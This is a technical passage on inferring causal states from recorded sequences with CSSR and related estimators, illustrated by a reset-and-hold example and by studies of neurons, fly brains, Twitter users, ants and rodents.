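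Resetting the agent to a known state lets the experimenter compare different inputs from the same starting point. It also removes the unknown early history that might otherwise act as a hidden cause. Software can often restart from a saved copy, including its memory and random seed. Animals and people can't, and returning an animal to the same starting box does not restore its internal state.

Boots and colleagues could use a reset in their experiment with a simulated robot and camera. They collected 10,000 runs of seven steps each, starting from random positions and taking random actions. Without a reset, one can cut a long record into pieces and treat each piece as if it began with a reset. Boots and colleagues note that this is only approximately correct, because actions in one piece affect the situations in which later pieces begin.

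A single long record is a safe substitute only if it represents the whole process. Barnett and Crutchfield ensure this by assuming that processes are ergodic, meaning that the frequencies in any one long run approach the true probabilities. An agent that settles permanently into one of two habits breaks this assumption, because its record contains no information about the other habit.

The experiment can also change the agent if the agent learns. Suppose an agent in the zero-error example starts with the hold-based rule and learns how reliable its sensor is. After receiving many false reports, it might start to require two matching 1s before holding again. The analyst would then find the "both" rule, which the perturbations had produced. Barnett and Crutchfield similarly argue that perception-action cycles go beyond ordinary experiment design, which assumes that what is learned does not affect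 the data.

With software, the experimenter can switch learning off or give each perturbation to a fresh copy of the same saved agent. With animals, perturbing rarely and comparing the first responses with later ones helps. Comparison with an unperturbed group can separate changes caused by the experiment from those that would have happened anyway.

An agent's behavior may also change during a passive recording. Suppose a controller follows the hold-based rule for the first half of a record and the reset-based rule for the second, with occasional mismatches throughout. In the pooled data, a second hold follows about half of the mismatches, so the controller appears to act at random, although it followed a definite rule at every step. Fitting a model to the first half and testing it on the second would expose the change. This test would not show whether the agent had learned a new rule or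 had always had a hidden mode that rarely switches, because a single switch is compatible with both.

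## Estimating the states from recorded sequences

The definition of causal states uses exact probabilities, but a recorded sequence gives only counts. Suppose a 1 followed one history 18 times out of 36 and another history 146 times out of 164. The analyst has to judge whether the two histories predict different futures or the difference in counts is due to chance. Estimation methods differ mainly in how they make this judgement for many histories at once.

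The standard method is Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR), which Shalizi and Shalizi introduced for sequences of discrete symbols. The analyst sets L, the length of the longest history to consider, and the test size, the probability that a statistical test finds a difference where none exists.

### How CSSR works

1. **Count.** Go through the data once and count every sequence of up to L + 1 symbols. The counts give an estimated next-symbol distribution for each history of up to L symbols.
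2. **Start with one state.** Put the empty history in it, which amounts to assuming that the past does not matter.
3. **Lengthen the histories.** Add one earlier symbol to each history and test whether the longer history has the same next-symbol distribution as the state it came from. If the test finds no difference, leave it there.
4. **Reassign or split.** If the test does find a difference, compare the longer history with the other existing states and move it to one that fits, choosing the closest if several do. Create a new state only if none fits. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to length L.
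5. **Make the transitions deterministic.** For each state and symbol, check that adding the symbol takes all the state's histories to the same next state. Where it does not, split the state, then check everything again, because a split can upset other transitions.

The last step makes the model unifilar, which is why CSSR can test only the next symbol even though causal states concern the whole future. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* that a unifilar model that predicts the next symbol optimally also predicts every longer future optimally. The model predicts one symbol, moves to the state that the symbol determines, predicts the next symbol from there, and so on.

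Standard computer science procedures for making an automaton deterministic can combine histories that have different forecasts. Step 5 avoids this by only splitting states. For the statistical test, Shalizi and colleagues used Kolmogorov-Smirnov and found that the choice of test made little difference to the results.

### The reset-and-hold record

The joint record of the reset-and-hold example has four symbols, one for each action-observation pair: 00 and 01 for resets, 10 and 11 for holds. The sensor error is again 0.1.

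With histories of one symbol, CSSR finds four different forecasts. After 00, the next symbol is 11 with probability 0.18 and 10 with probability 0.82. After 01, it is 11 with probability 0.82 and 10 with probability 0.18. After 10, the controller always resets, so 00 and 01 are equally likely. After 11, the controller may hold again or reset, so any symbol can follow.

Adding an earlier symbol changes the forecast only for histories that end in 11:

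| History | Visits in 1,000 steps | Chance of a reset next | Chance of 11 next | Chance of 10 next | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 364 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | mixed |
| 11 11 | 164 | 1 | 0 | 0 | α |
| 01 11 | 164 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | γ11 |
| 00 11 | 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | γ01 |

The history 11 11 has the same forecast as 10, so CSSR moves it to α, the state that contains 10. Two symbols always identify the state in this record, so L = 2 suffices. The one-symbol history 11 is ambiguous, and CSSR discards the temporary state that contains it before step 5.

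Whether CSSR separates the remaining histories depends on the length of the record. If two histories have n and m visits and are followed by a 1 with probabilities p and q, the standard error of the difference between their estimated probabilities is

√( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m ).

A test size of 0.001 requires a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. In a record of N = 1,000 steps, γ01 has about 36 visits and differs from γ11 by 4.5 standard errors, so the test usually separates them. At N = 200, γ01 has about 7 visits and the difference is only 2.0 standard errors.

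The states β1 and γ11 are harder to tell apart by their forecasts, which are 0.82 and 0.89. At N = 1,000 they differ by 1.9 standard errors, so CSSR puts the histories 01 and 01 11 in one state. The test alone would need about 2,900 steps to separate the two states even half the time. Step 5 corrects this merger. If 11 follows 01, the record ends in 01 11, which belongs to the shared state. If 11 follows 01 11, the record ends in 11 11, which belongs to α. The same state and symbol lead to two different states, so CSSR splits the shared state, which gives the correct five-state model.

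Step 5 does not help with γ01 and γ11, because both return to α after either observation. At N = 200, a test size of 0.001 therefore tends to merge them. The merged state predicts a 1 with probability 0.82, which is wrong for both. (With so few visits, the history 00 11 may instead look most like β0. Step 5 would then split it off, and CSSR would find the correct model by luck.)

An analyst with a rough idea of the states can estimate the necessary record length in advance. If the states take up shares π₁ and π₂ of the time, they differ by z standard errors when

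N = z² × [ p(1 − p)/π₁ + q(1 − q)/π₂ ] / (p − q)².

The test needs about 540 steps (z = 3.3) to separate the two γ states half the time, and about 1,000 steps (z ≈ 4.6) to separate them nine times in ten. It needs this many mostly because γ01 takes up only 3.6% of the record.

### When CSSR converges, and how to choose L

Shalizi and Shalizi prove that the probability of putting any history in the wrong state goes to zero as the record grows, under three conditions:

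- The forecast after a given history does not change over time. An agent that is still learning violates this condition.
- The process has finitely many causal states.
- Every causal state contains at least one history of length L or less.

The test size affects how many false splits occur in a finite record, but not the limit. Once the states are correct, the error in the predicted probabilities falls as 1/√N.

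If L is too small, CSSR cannot find the true states, however long the record. *General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (2019), which applies CSSR to recordings from fly brains, warns that too short a memory also leads to poor predictions. If L is too large, most histories occur too rarely for their probabilities to be estimated. Shalizi and Shalizi give the boundary as

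L < log N / h,

where h is the entropy rate. The analyst rarely knows h in advance, but it cannot exceed log k, where k is the number of symbols, so log N / log k is a conservative limit. For the reset-and-hold record, with k = 4 and N = 1,000, the conservative limit is 4.98, which allows histories of 4 symbols. The true entropy rate is 0.79 bits per step, which would allow 12.

The statistical tests may require a smaller maximum L than the conservative limit. Kimpson and O'Leary (2026), in *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts*, used CSSR to look for memory in the timing of fast radio bursts, which are millisecond flashes of radio waves. They note that the chi-squared test, a common choice for step 3, is reliable only if the expected count for each combination of history and next symbol is at least a few. That count is roughly N / k^(L+1). For the reset-and-hold record at N = 1,000,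 it is 16 when L = 2, 4 when L = 3 and 1 when L = 4. So L = 4 is within the conservative limit, but its expected count is too low for the test to be reliable.

*Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (2025) instead chooses the L that minimises the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises each extra parameter. If every possible history of length L counts towards the penalty, BIC is lowest at L = 2 for a reset-and-hold record of 1,000 steps. For records shorter than about 400 steps, it is lowest at L = 1, which is too short to find the γ states.

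The running time of CSSR is at most O(k^(2L+1)) + O(N). The second term covers the single pass through the data, and the first covers everything else. The first term's bound is reached only if nearly every history becomes its own state, one at a time. With four symbols, k^(2L+1) is about 262,000 for L = 4 and about 17 billion for L = 8. CSSR usually takes far less time on real records because many histories never occur. In the reset-and-hold system, only 40 of the 256 four-symbol histories can occur.

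### Performance on finite records

Shalizi and Shalizi tested CSSR on the Even Process and on a seven-state process from a study of how people predict sequences. They compared it with hidden Markov models, which need not be unifilar. They fitted hidden Markov models with one to ten states and kept the one that did best on a second record. The error in the table, which can range from 0 to 2, is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of all ten-symbol sequences.

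| Process | N | CSSR error | CSSR states | Hidden Markov error | Hidden Markov states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Process (2 states) | 100 | 1.10 | 1.6 | 1.27 | 6.6 |
| | 1,000 | 0.19 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 5.6 |
| | 10,000 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| Seven-state process | 100 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 1.41 | 4.5 |
| | 1,000 | 0.21 | 6.6 | 1.40 | 5.8 |
| | 10,000 | 0.06 | 7.2 | 1.40 | 2.3 |

The average of 2.2 states for the Even Process at N = 1,000 makes CSSR look more accurate than it was. With a test size of 0.001, CSSR found the correct states only sporadically at that length, and never at N = 100. The comparison with hidden Markov models also favours CSSR somewhat, because those models started with every state connected to every other. Shalizi and Shalizi acknowledge that models with the right structure would have done much better.

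CSSR can also return too many states, even when every individual test result is reasonable. Paulson and Griffin (2015), in *Minimum Probabilistic Finite State Learning Problem on Finite Data Sets*, construct a binary sequence in which the history 10 is statistically compatible with both 00 and 11. CSSR groups 10 with 11, the better match. But appending a 0 to 10 and to 11 leads to different states, so step 5 splits the pair, giving a four-state model. Grouping 10 with 00 would have passed the same tests, needed no split, and produced only three states.

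Paulson and Griffin prove that finding the smallest model consistent with a finite record is NP-hard, so any fast method will sometimes return more states than necessary. They also give an exact method based on integer programming. In their worst case for histories of two symbols, CSSR returns k² states when about two thirds as many would be enough. The number of inferred states is therefore a weaker finding than the forecasts based on them.

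### Conditioning on inputs

CSSR models a process without inputs, such as the joint record. To model the agent or the environment as a channel, an analyst can use transCSSR, a Python program that adapts CSSR to infer epsilon-transducers. The main change is in the counts. For a history h of input-output pairs, the estimated probability of output y after input x is

P(y | x, h) ≈ N(h, x, y) / N(h, x),

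where N(h, x) is the number of times x followed h. Dividing by N(h, x) removes the frequency of the input itself, as the channel states of Barnett and Crutchfield require. Each comparison of two histories now covers every input, and the final step checks the next state for each pair of input and output.

For the reset-and-hold controller, the observation is the input and the next action is the output. In a record of 200 steps, the controller receives a report of 1 about 40 times in mode β, after which it always holds, and about 33 times in mode γ, after which it always resets. Because the controller has no randomness, 200 steps are enough to separate these modes, though not the two γ states of the joint model. An agent that responded at random would require as much data as the sensor readings do.

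Conditioning on inputs leaves less data for each estimate, and some combinations of state and input may have none. On the environment side of the same record, α has only resets and β1 has only holds. Because the two states share no input, no test can separate them, and a program that merges histories unless a test distinguishes them might merge these states. The merged state would then predict a 1 with probability 0.82 after a hold in α, although the record contains no such hold. The program should treat combinations without data as unknown rather than as evidence that the states agree.

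Random actions would fill those cells, but the environment channel has infinitely many causal states, which violates the second convergence condition. CSSR would find more states as the record grew, so the number of states in its model would mostly reflect the length of the recording. The forecasts get closer together just below 0.9 as 1s accumulate, so each further state takes far more data to find. For a 50% chance of separating the states with forecasts of 0.82 and 0.89, CSSR needs about 540 holds from each. The next pair needs about 27,000 each, and the pair after that about 2 million.

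### Estimating a causal blanket

A similar grouping can estimate the variables that cross the boundary. To apply the equivalence relation of *Causal blankets* to real data, an analyst would take recent histories of length L from both the agent and the environment. For each pair of agent histories, the analyst would test whether the distribution of the environment's next symbol differs between the two, running one test for each environment history, and merge the pair if no test found a difference. The resulting groups give the active part, and repeating the procedure with the agent and environment swapped gives the sensory part.

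The number of contexts grows quickly with the history length L because each context combines two histories. If the agent has kₓ symbols and the environment has k_y, there are (kₓ × k_y)^L contexts. In the four-bit ring, each side has two bits and therefore four symbols, which gives 16 contexts for L = 1, 256 for L = 2 and 4,096 for L = 3. In a record of 10,000 steps, each context would appear about 625, 39 and 2.4 times on average, respectively. One step of history is enough to find the ring's blanket, but an analyst would have to try longer histories to know that.

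Merging histories by statistical tests can also give inconsistent classes. A rare history B may be statistically indistinguishable from both A and C, although A and C clearly differ, so the result depends on which pair the analyst merges first. CSSR has the same problem, but its determinism step can undo some bad merges. Estimating a blanket involves no such step, because a blanket need not contain enough information to update itself.

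### Other estimators

The main alternatives to CSSR make different assumptions and return different kinds of model:

| Method | Main assumption | What it returns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSSR | Finitely many states, each with a short identifying history | Discrete states and transitions | Rare histories and small differences |
| Bayesian structural inference | The true structure is among the candidates | A probability for each candidate | The number of candidates |
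| Spectral learning | A small number of tests determines all the others | A vector of predictions | Extracting discrete states from the vector |
| Kernel methods | A suitable measure of similarity between sequences | A position for each history in a space of predictions | Choosing the similarity measure, and computing cost |
| Neural predictor with clustering | Training finds a good predictor | Clusters of internal vectors or forecasts | No general guarantee that the clusters are causal states |

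**Bayesian structural inference** calculates how probable each candidate machine is given the data, so it can show that a short record supports several structures about equally well. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) uses a library of topological epsilon-machines, whose states differ in which sequences can follow them, not just in how probable those sequences are. In this library, the only candidate structure for a process in which every sequence can occur has a single state.

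This is a serious restriction for the reset-and-hold record, because the states β1 and β0 allow the same continuations with different probabilities, and so do γ11 and γ01. The closest model in the library has three states, one for each mode of the controller. The paper describes the extension to other unifilar models as straightforward, but it would make the library far larger. With five states and four symbols, each of the 20 combinations of state and symbol can lead to any of the five states or be forbidden. That gives 6²⁰ transition tables, about 3.7 quadrillion, including relabelled copies and many unusable ones.

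**Spectral learning** applies matrix factorisation to the table of histories and tests that underlies predictive state representations, to find a small set of predictions that determines all the others. This suits the reset-and-hold environment, where two numbers can describe any history even though there are infinitely many causal states.

Hefny and colleagues turn the problem into two regressions. The first uses features of the history to predict how observations will depend on the actions taken, over a window of the next few steps and over a window one step longer. The second finds a linear map from the shorter window's predictions to the longer one's. After each action and observation, a known update rule turns the longer window's prediction into the next state. Because the method doesn't search for hidden states by trial and error, it avoids the poor local solutions that standard methods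 for hidden Markov models can settle on.

Hefny and colleagues' error bound shrinks with more data if the blind policy they assume explores enough. They note that the two regressions use data inefficiently, so they refine the result by gradient descent.

The spectral approach did best on small problems in a January 2026 benchmark. The guide *CSSR*, part of the documentation for the software package emic, reports how often each of three methods recovered standard test processes. State merging, a bottom-up alternative to CSSR, starts with many states and combines them.

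| Method | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSSR | 67% | 89% | 100% |
| Spectral learning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| State merging | 56% | 78% | 89% |

Every figure is close to a multiple of one ninth, so each may come from as few as nine runs. Unlike the original CSSR, the emic version tolerates differences of up to 15% between proportions before it applies a test, and it can merge states with similar forecasts at the end. Both features reduce false splits in simple processes, but in the reset-and-hold record they could merge β1 and γ11, which have similar forecasts and different successors.

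**Kernel methods** work directly on continuous signals, without cutting them into symbols. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two sequences are. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* uses kernels to represent each causal state as a point in a geometric space, where states that predict similar futures lie close together.

*Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) shows that an analyst can combine kernels to handle records that mix types of data, such as a temperature and an on/off setting. If the states move continuously through this space, the model becomes a diffusion, a random motion whose drift and spread depend on the current position. Data sampled too coarsely for the motion to look continuous need further work. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) stresses that the geometry also makes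 it possible to work with sets of causal states too large or complicated to list.

**Neural predictors** can also handle long histories. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next. An analyst trains the network to predict the next symbol, then clusters the vectors it produces. Baltieri and colleagues note that researchers often use finite-state controllers to interpret recurrent policies, and cite Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) as an example.

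The clusters may not be causal states, because a network can represent two histories differently and still make the same predictions after both. Clustering the forecasts avoids this, but one-step forecasts are not enough. They would be close for β1 and γ11, whereas two-step forecasts would differ because only β1 can lead to another hold.

Clusters also need to be checked for determinism. *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009) gives the example of two histories, aaba and abba, that might fall into one cluster because their forecasts match but lead to different clusters after the same next symbol. The paper treats such conflicts as unavoidable with finite data and adds a step to resolve them.

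### Checking the fitted model

**Varying L and the test size.** With enough data, the reset-and-hold record gives four states at L = 1 and five at every larger L. A count that keeps rising with L suggests false splits, memory longer than L, or infinitely many states. The test size matters more as the number of tests grows. The reset-and-hold record contains up to 74 different histories of one to four symbols. If each is tested once, a test size of 0.05 would produce up to four false alarms per record on average, and a test size of 0.001 would produce fewer than one per ten records.

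Kimpson and O'Leary found that their results barely changed for test sizes from 0.0001 to 0.01, but depended on L. One of their sources showed memory only at L = 5, the largest value they tried, so they could not tell whether the estimate had settled.

It helps to try several ways of converting the signal into symbols, because a poor choice can make a fixed rule look random. For example, the thermostat switches at 19 and 21 degrees. If an analyst records its readings only as above or below 20, a reading labelled "below 20" sometimes turns the heater on and sometimes doesn't. Dividing the signal at 19 and 21 recovers the rule. Dividing those ranges further also preserves it but leaves less data for each history. At N = 1,000, the conservative limit on L is 9 for two symbols, 4 for four symbols and 3 for eight.

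Kimpson and O'Leary tried three ways of dividing the waiting times between bursts into four bins. The table gives the statistical complexity in bits for their two best-recorded sources:

| Bins | FRB 20121102A | FRB 20201124A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of waiting times | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| Equal widths | 0 | 0 |
| Equal widths on a logarithmic scale | 1.01 | 0 |

Equal-width bins put most of the waiting times in one bin, which hides any pattern. For the second source, the evidence of memory depends on the choice of bins.

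Comparing a record with shuffled copies can help show whether the memory that CSSR finds in it is real. Shuffling destroys the record's order but keeps the frequency of each symbol, so any memory that CSSR finds in the copies is spurious. Kimpson and O'Leary shuffled each source's waiting times 1,000 times. With four equally filled bins, fewer than 1% of the copies matched the complexity of the real record for either source in the table.

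CSSR also often infers too few states. In simulated records with two hidden states, it returned a single state in half to three quarters of cases with two symbols, and in about a tenth of cases with four or five. Longer records hardly helped. A one-state result therefore does not show that a process has no memory. Kimpson and O'Leary also measured the mutual information between neighbouring symbols and found structure in some real records where CSSR had found none.

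**Histories should not span separate recordings.** Joining sessions end to end creates up to L histories at each join that never happened. For FRB 20121102A, joins affected at most 12% of the histories, but when Kimpson and O'Leary counted only histories within a session, the complexity with four symbols fell from 1.12 bits to 0. The apparent memory came from differences between sessions, not from the order of bursts within them. The same problem can arise with an animal's daily trials or a robot's separate runs.

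A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled data. Resampling single symbols would destroy the sequence's memory, so analysts resample blocks of consecutive symbols, which preserves the order within each block. Kimpson and O'Leary's 95% interval for the complexity of FRB 20121102A ran from 0 to 1.62 bits because most resamples gave a value near 0 or 1, depending on whether a test detected a split. Their blocks were also much shorter than a typical session, so the resampling broke up the between-session differences that produced the result.

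Joining blocks creates false histories at the boundaries, as joining sessions does. Cutting a reset-and-hold record of 1,000 steps into blocks of 10 and rejoining them at random could corrupt about 200 of the two-symbol histories, for instance by placing two resets in a row. Counting histories only within blocks avoids this.

**A fitted model should be tested on data that played no part in the fit.** The held-out data should be a continuous stretch, so that each prediction can use the steps that came before it. The correct reset-and-hold model has an average loss of 0.790 bits per step, against 0.808 for the four-state model that merges γ01 and γ11. Over 1,000 held-out steps, the correct model's total loss is lower by about 18 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the difference is usually clear. Over 200 steps, the difference is about 3.6 bits with a standard deviation of 3.4, which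 is too small to separate the models reliably. A model can therefore predict well on average and still be wrong about a rare state. Good average prediction is also no evidence that the model is right about inputs that the loop never produces.

An analyst can check the fitted model by simulating records of the same length as the original and comparing features such as how often particular sequences occur. The four-state model produces the sequence 00 11 11 about 30 times in 1,000 steps, whereas the real system produces it about 18 times. The analyst can also run CSSR on the simulated records. If it often fails to recover the model that generated them, the original record was probably too short to establish that model's structure.

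## What has been recovered from animals and people

Most researchers who have inferred causal states from living things modelled a stream of outputs without any inputs. *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* (Haslinger, Klinkner and Shalizi, 2010) models the electrical spikes of one rat neuron this way. *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (Muñoz, Leung and colleagues, 2019) models voltages in the brains of fruit flies, and *Predictability of User Behavior in Social Media* (Darmon, Sylvester and colleagues, 2013) models people's activity on Twitter.

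Two studies from the summer of 2026 used inputs as well and modelled the agent channel. Maruyama, Crosscombe and colleagues tracked ants and their neighbours in *ϵ-Machine and ϵ-Transducer Analysis of Functional Differentiation in Ant Collectives*. Nicoletti and Celani analysed the decisions of rats and mice in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*. No published study appears to have modelled a whole loop, and nobody appears to have applied the method of *Causal blankets* to recorded data.

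| Subjects | Output symbols | Longest history | States | Inputs in the model | What it models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rat neuron | Spike or none, every millisecond | 21 ms (spontaneous firing), 25 ms (whisker stimulation) | 14 and 29, after pruning | None | Output stream |
| 13 fruit flies | Voltage above its median or not, every millisecond | 2 to 11 ms | Varies with history length | None | Output stream |
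| 3,000 Twitter users | Posted or not, every 10 minutes | 10 to 110 minutes | 1 to 4 for 79% of users | None | Output stream |
| Ants from three colonies | Moving or still, every second | 4 seconds | 152 | Changes in the number of close neighbours | Agent channel |
| Rats and mice | Choices in laboratory tasks | No fixed limit | Few | Observations during the task | Agent channel |

### A neuron's spikes

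Haslinger and colleagues applied CSSR to 90 seconds of spontaneous firing from a neuron in the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. CSSR produced 315 states, which were too many to interpret, so they removed the rarest states one at a time for as long as the model could still generate the record, and used BIC to choose among the resulting models. The chosen model has 14 states. In the baseline state, the neuron fires with probability 0.01 per millisecond. A spike starts a chain of the other 13 states, which cover the brief recovery period after a spike and the raised chance of a second or third spike.

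Other neurons are known to show both features, which supports this reading of the states. Haslinger and colleagues also checked the model against the distribution of intervals between spikes, which CSSR does not use directly. They simulated 10,000 records from the model, and the resulting 99% bounds enclosed almost the entire real distribution. A model fitted to 75 seconds of the record also did fairly well on the other 15. On a stricter test of spike timing, it fitted the held-out data less well, probably because the neuron's behaviour drifted. Pruning lowered the statistical complexity from 1.78 to 1.02 bits, so the 14 states are a simplification of what CSSR found.

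When an apparatus deflected the whiskers every 125 milliseconds, the pruned model had 29 states, three of which Haslinger and colleagues attribute to the stimulus. They did not give the model the stimulus times, so a stimulus could affect its state only through the spikes that followed. Using BIC, they selected a history length of 25 milliseconds, the longest they tried, so a longer one might have changed the model.

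In a simulation from the same paper, a neuron's firing rate follows an external signal that peaks once a second, so the neuron itself has no memory. CSSR still found 16 states. After one spike, the model enters states in which a stimulus is possible but unlikely, and a second spike within 3 milliseconds moves it to states that represent the response to a stimulus. The states track what an observer can infer about the signal from the spikes. A transducer that received the signal as its input would need only one state.

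Haslinger and colleagues could still measure how strongly the stimulus affected firing, by comparing the firing rate at each moment after a stimulus with the model's forecast. The gap exceeded 1 bit per millisecond for the simulated neuron but never exceeded 0.02 bits for the real one, which fired only 0.1 to 0.2 times per stimulus. This comparison does not model the response itself. Modelling the response with CSSR became possible only with *transCSSR*.

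### Fly brains under anaesthesia

Muñoz and colleagues asked whether statistical complexity distinguishes a waking fly brain from an anaesthetised one. They recorded voltage at 15 sites in each fly's brain for 18 seconds while the fly was awake and 18 seconds under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Complexity was generally higher in waking flies, and the difference grew when CSSR was run with longer histories. With histories of 2 milliseconds, complexity was higher under anaesthesia.

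The statistical support is mixed. Anaesthesia had no significant effect on complexity overall (p = 0.645), but its effect depended strongly on history length (p = 0.0001). Eight of the 15 sites showed a significant drop in complexity for at least one history length above 2 milliseconds. That result comes from 150 tests that were not corrected for multiple comparisons. If anaesthesia had no effect, a 5% threshold would still produce about seven false positives.

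The state counts mean little here. In one example with 3-millisecond histories, the waking fly's model had a complexity of 2.96 bits. Three binary symbols allow only eight histories, and eight equally common states would give 3 bits, so CSSR must have given every history its own state. Complexity also kept rising up to the longest history Muñoz and colleagues tried. They conclude that the signal's memory is longer than 11 milliseconds, and argue that a model with too short a memory can still separate the two conditions.

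They also acknowledge that some recordings were not strictly stationary, and expect this to make the complexities too low. Drift can also raise the complexities, as it did in the radio-burst data, because recent symbols then carry information about the signal's current level.

### People on Twitter, and worms

Darmon and colleagues recorded whether each of 3,000 active Twitter users posted in each ten-minute window of the day over seven weeks. They used CSSR to fit a model to each user's first 45 days, choosing the history length by cross-validation, and tested it on the last four. The models had one state for 12.8% of users, two for 58.8%, three for 4.4%, four for 3.3%, and more than four for the remaining fifth.

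For most users, the inferred model has two states, and its only memory is whether the user posted in the last ten minutes. Darmon and colleagues describe these users as alternating between active and passive periods.

The models improved on a baseline that always predicts a user's more common behaviour, but mostly for people who posted in more than a fifth of the windows. This is partly because each scored forecast names only the more likely outcome. If someone's chance of posting rises from 2% to 30% after a post, the model and the baseline both still predict no post, so they score the same even though the model captures the effect of the earlier post. A score based on the predicted probabilities would have reflected this difference.

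Darmon and colleagues also trained an echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random internal connections, on each user's data. It performed about as well as the causal-state models for most users. The causal-state models tended to do better when a user's behaviour was similar in the training and test periods, and the network tended to do better when the behaviour had changed.

Darmon and colleagues call the lack of external inputs one of the biggest weaknesses of their approach. A user may post in bursts because they are replying to friends, watching a football match or taking a lunch break, and, as with the simulated neuron, these outside causes can look like internal states.

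Work on the worm *C. elegans* uses states closely related to causal states. *Maximally predictive states* (Costa, Ahamed and colleagues, 2021) joins successive measurements into sequences, divides the sequences into discrete states, and chooses the sequence length that makes the states most informative about the near future. The transitions between states reveal slower patterns, such as long-lived modes of behaviour. *A Markovian dynamics for C. elegans behavior across scales* (2023) applies the method to sequences of worm postures and uses the result to simulate the postures and the worm's path. This is again a model of an output stream. The method also does not test whether two states predict the same future, so its number of states is not an estimate of the number of causal states.

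### From ant videos to a state diagram

The ant study went further because Maruyama and colleagues recorded something each ant could sense. They used the species *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, whose workers reproduce by cloning, so colony members are genetically very similar. All the ants came from inside the nest, which reduced differences in age and experience. Even so, some stayed in a dense cluster while a few explored the arena alone, and they kept these roles for minutes to hours.

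The steps from video to model were as follows:

1. **Tracking.** A camera filmed 50 or 64 ants in a shallow dish 100 mm across, at 60 frames per second. A neural network located the ants in each frame, and software linked the positions into paths. The analysis left out ants that the software lost.
2. **Output.** Maruyama and colleagues kept one position per second and wrote 1 if the ant had moved at all and 0 if it had not.
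3. **Input.** They counted the other ants within 15 pixels and wrote 1 if the count had changed since the previous second and 0 if it had not.
4. **Inference.** They ran CSSR with histories of up to four seconds, both on each ant separately and on the pooled records of all the ants.

For the pooled records, they compared a transducer with two simpler models:

| Model | Possible four-second histories | States | Mean accuracy |
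|---|---|---|---|
| Past movement only | 16 | 13 | 80.3% |
| Past movement and neighbour changes | 256 | 152 | 80.4% |
| Neighbour changes only | 16 | 16 | 56.9% |

The first model is an ordinary epsilon-machine. In one of its states, the ant moves with high probability and remains in that state when it moves. Maruyama and colleagues identify this state with exploration and the other 12 with the irregular small movements of ants in the cluster. They also plotted the transducer's states along individual paths and found that explorers crossed the arena in a single state, while clustered ants passed through many.

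They conclude that all the ants may share one set of behavioural rules but use different parts of it. They also conclude that knowing how an ant's number of neighbours changes barely improves predictions of its next movement based on its own past.

### How much the ant model supports

The exploration state is the one containing the history "moved, moved, moved, moved". With four-second histories, any ant that keeps moving must reach this state and stay in it. A clustered ant that shuffles for four seconds enters it too, so the link with exploration comes from the ants' paths. Maruyama and colleagues add that fast ants are almost always in highly predictable states, although the model never receives their speed. This association is real, but one would expect it from any animal that tends to keep going once it is moving fast.

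The number of states is weak evidence of complexity. The first model merges only a few of the 16 possible histories and the third merges none, which suggests that the four-second limit strongly influenced the number of states. Pooling many hours of data also lets CSSR detect very small differences between histories.

Among the models of single ants, those of explorers had more states than those of clustered ants, and their transition probabilities were near 0 or 1. Maruyama and colleagues take this as a sign of deterministic behaviour. Small samples could contribute to both results, because an explorer rarely stops and so many of its histories are rare. A history that occurs twice can only give an estimate of 0, 0.5 or 1, and Muñoz and colleagues warn that CSSR tends to put poorly sampled histories in states of their own.

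Fitting one model to all the ants does not show that they share a mechanism either, because one can fit a single model to any group of animals. Animals with different rules would also use different parts of the model. A better test would compare the pooled model with a separate model fitted to each ant, using held-out data.

The main objection to the finding that neighbours don't matter for prediction is that the input was too coarse. It treated an arriving neighbour and a departing one alike and omitted touch and scent. When Maruyama and colleagues instead used the presence of neighbours as the input, the transducer shrank to 93 states but its accuracy didn't change. The main pattern also held when they sampled every half second or every two seconds, and stricter definitions of movement gave similar results. They accept that these checks don't rule out slower effects or effects that richer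 inputs might reveal.

They also argue that an input can cause behaviour without helping to predict it. They saw explorers reach the cluster and stop, but this happens rarely, and once an ant has stopped, its own stillness predicts that it will stay still. This is consistent with the transducer's advantage of 0.1 percentage points, or one extra correct forecast per ant about every 17 minutes. If an ant changes roles that rarely, forecasting every change perfectly would improve accuracy by no more than this.

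The timing is also a problem, because the input and output, as defined, seem to describe the same second. An ant that walks past its nestmates changes its own neighbour count, so the input is partly a result of the movement the model is supposed to predict. This should make the input look more useful than it is, so it doesn't undermine the finding of little predictive gain. But the transducer mixes the ant's responses to neighbours with the effects of its own walking. Using the previous second's change in neighbour count as the input would avoid this.

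Maruyama and colleagues also simulated many copies of the transducer together, with each ant's movements altering the inputs of the others. This forms a loop, but the researchers built its environment. The simulated ants moved realistically and formed small groups that soon dispersed, whereas real ants formed a large, lasting cluster. The difference may arise because the transducer lacks a longer memory or a response to chemical traces. It may also come from the simulation, which drew directions and speeds at random from the recorded distributions and replaced the dish's walls with edges that wrap around.

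### Controllers for rats and mice

Nicoletti and Celani modelled rats that had to accumulate evidence before choosing, and mice whose task changed without warning. Their finite-state controller has a set of internal states, a probability of each action in each state, and a rule for moving to the next state after an action and an observation. They fit it by maximising the probability of the recorded actions given the observations. The method therefore models the agent channel but not the environment.

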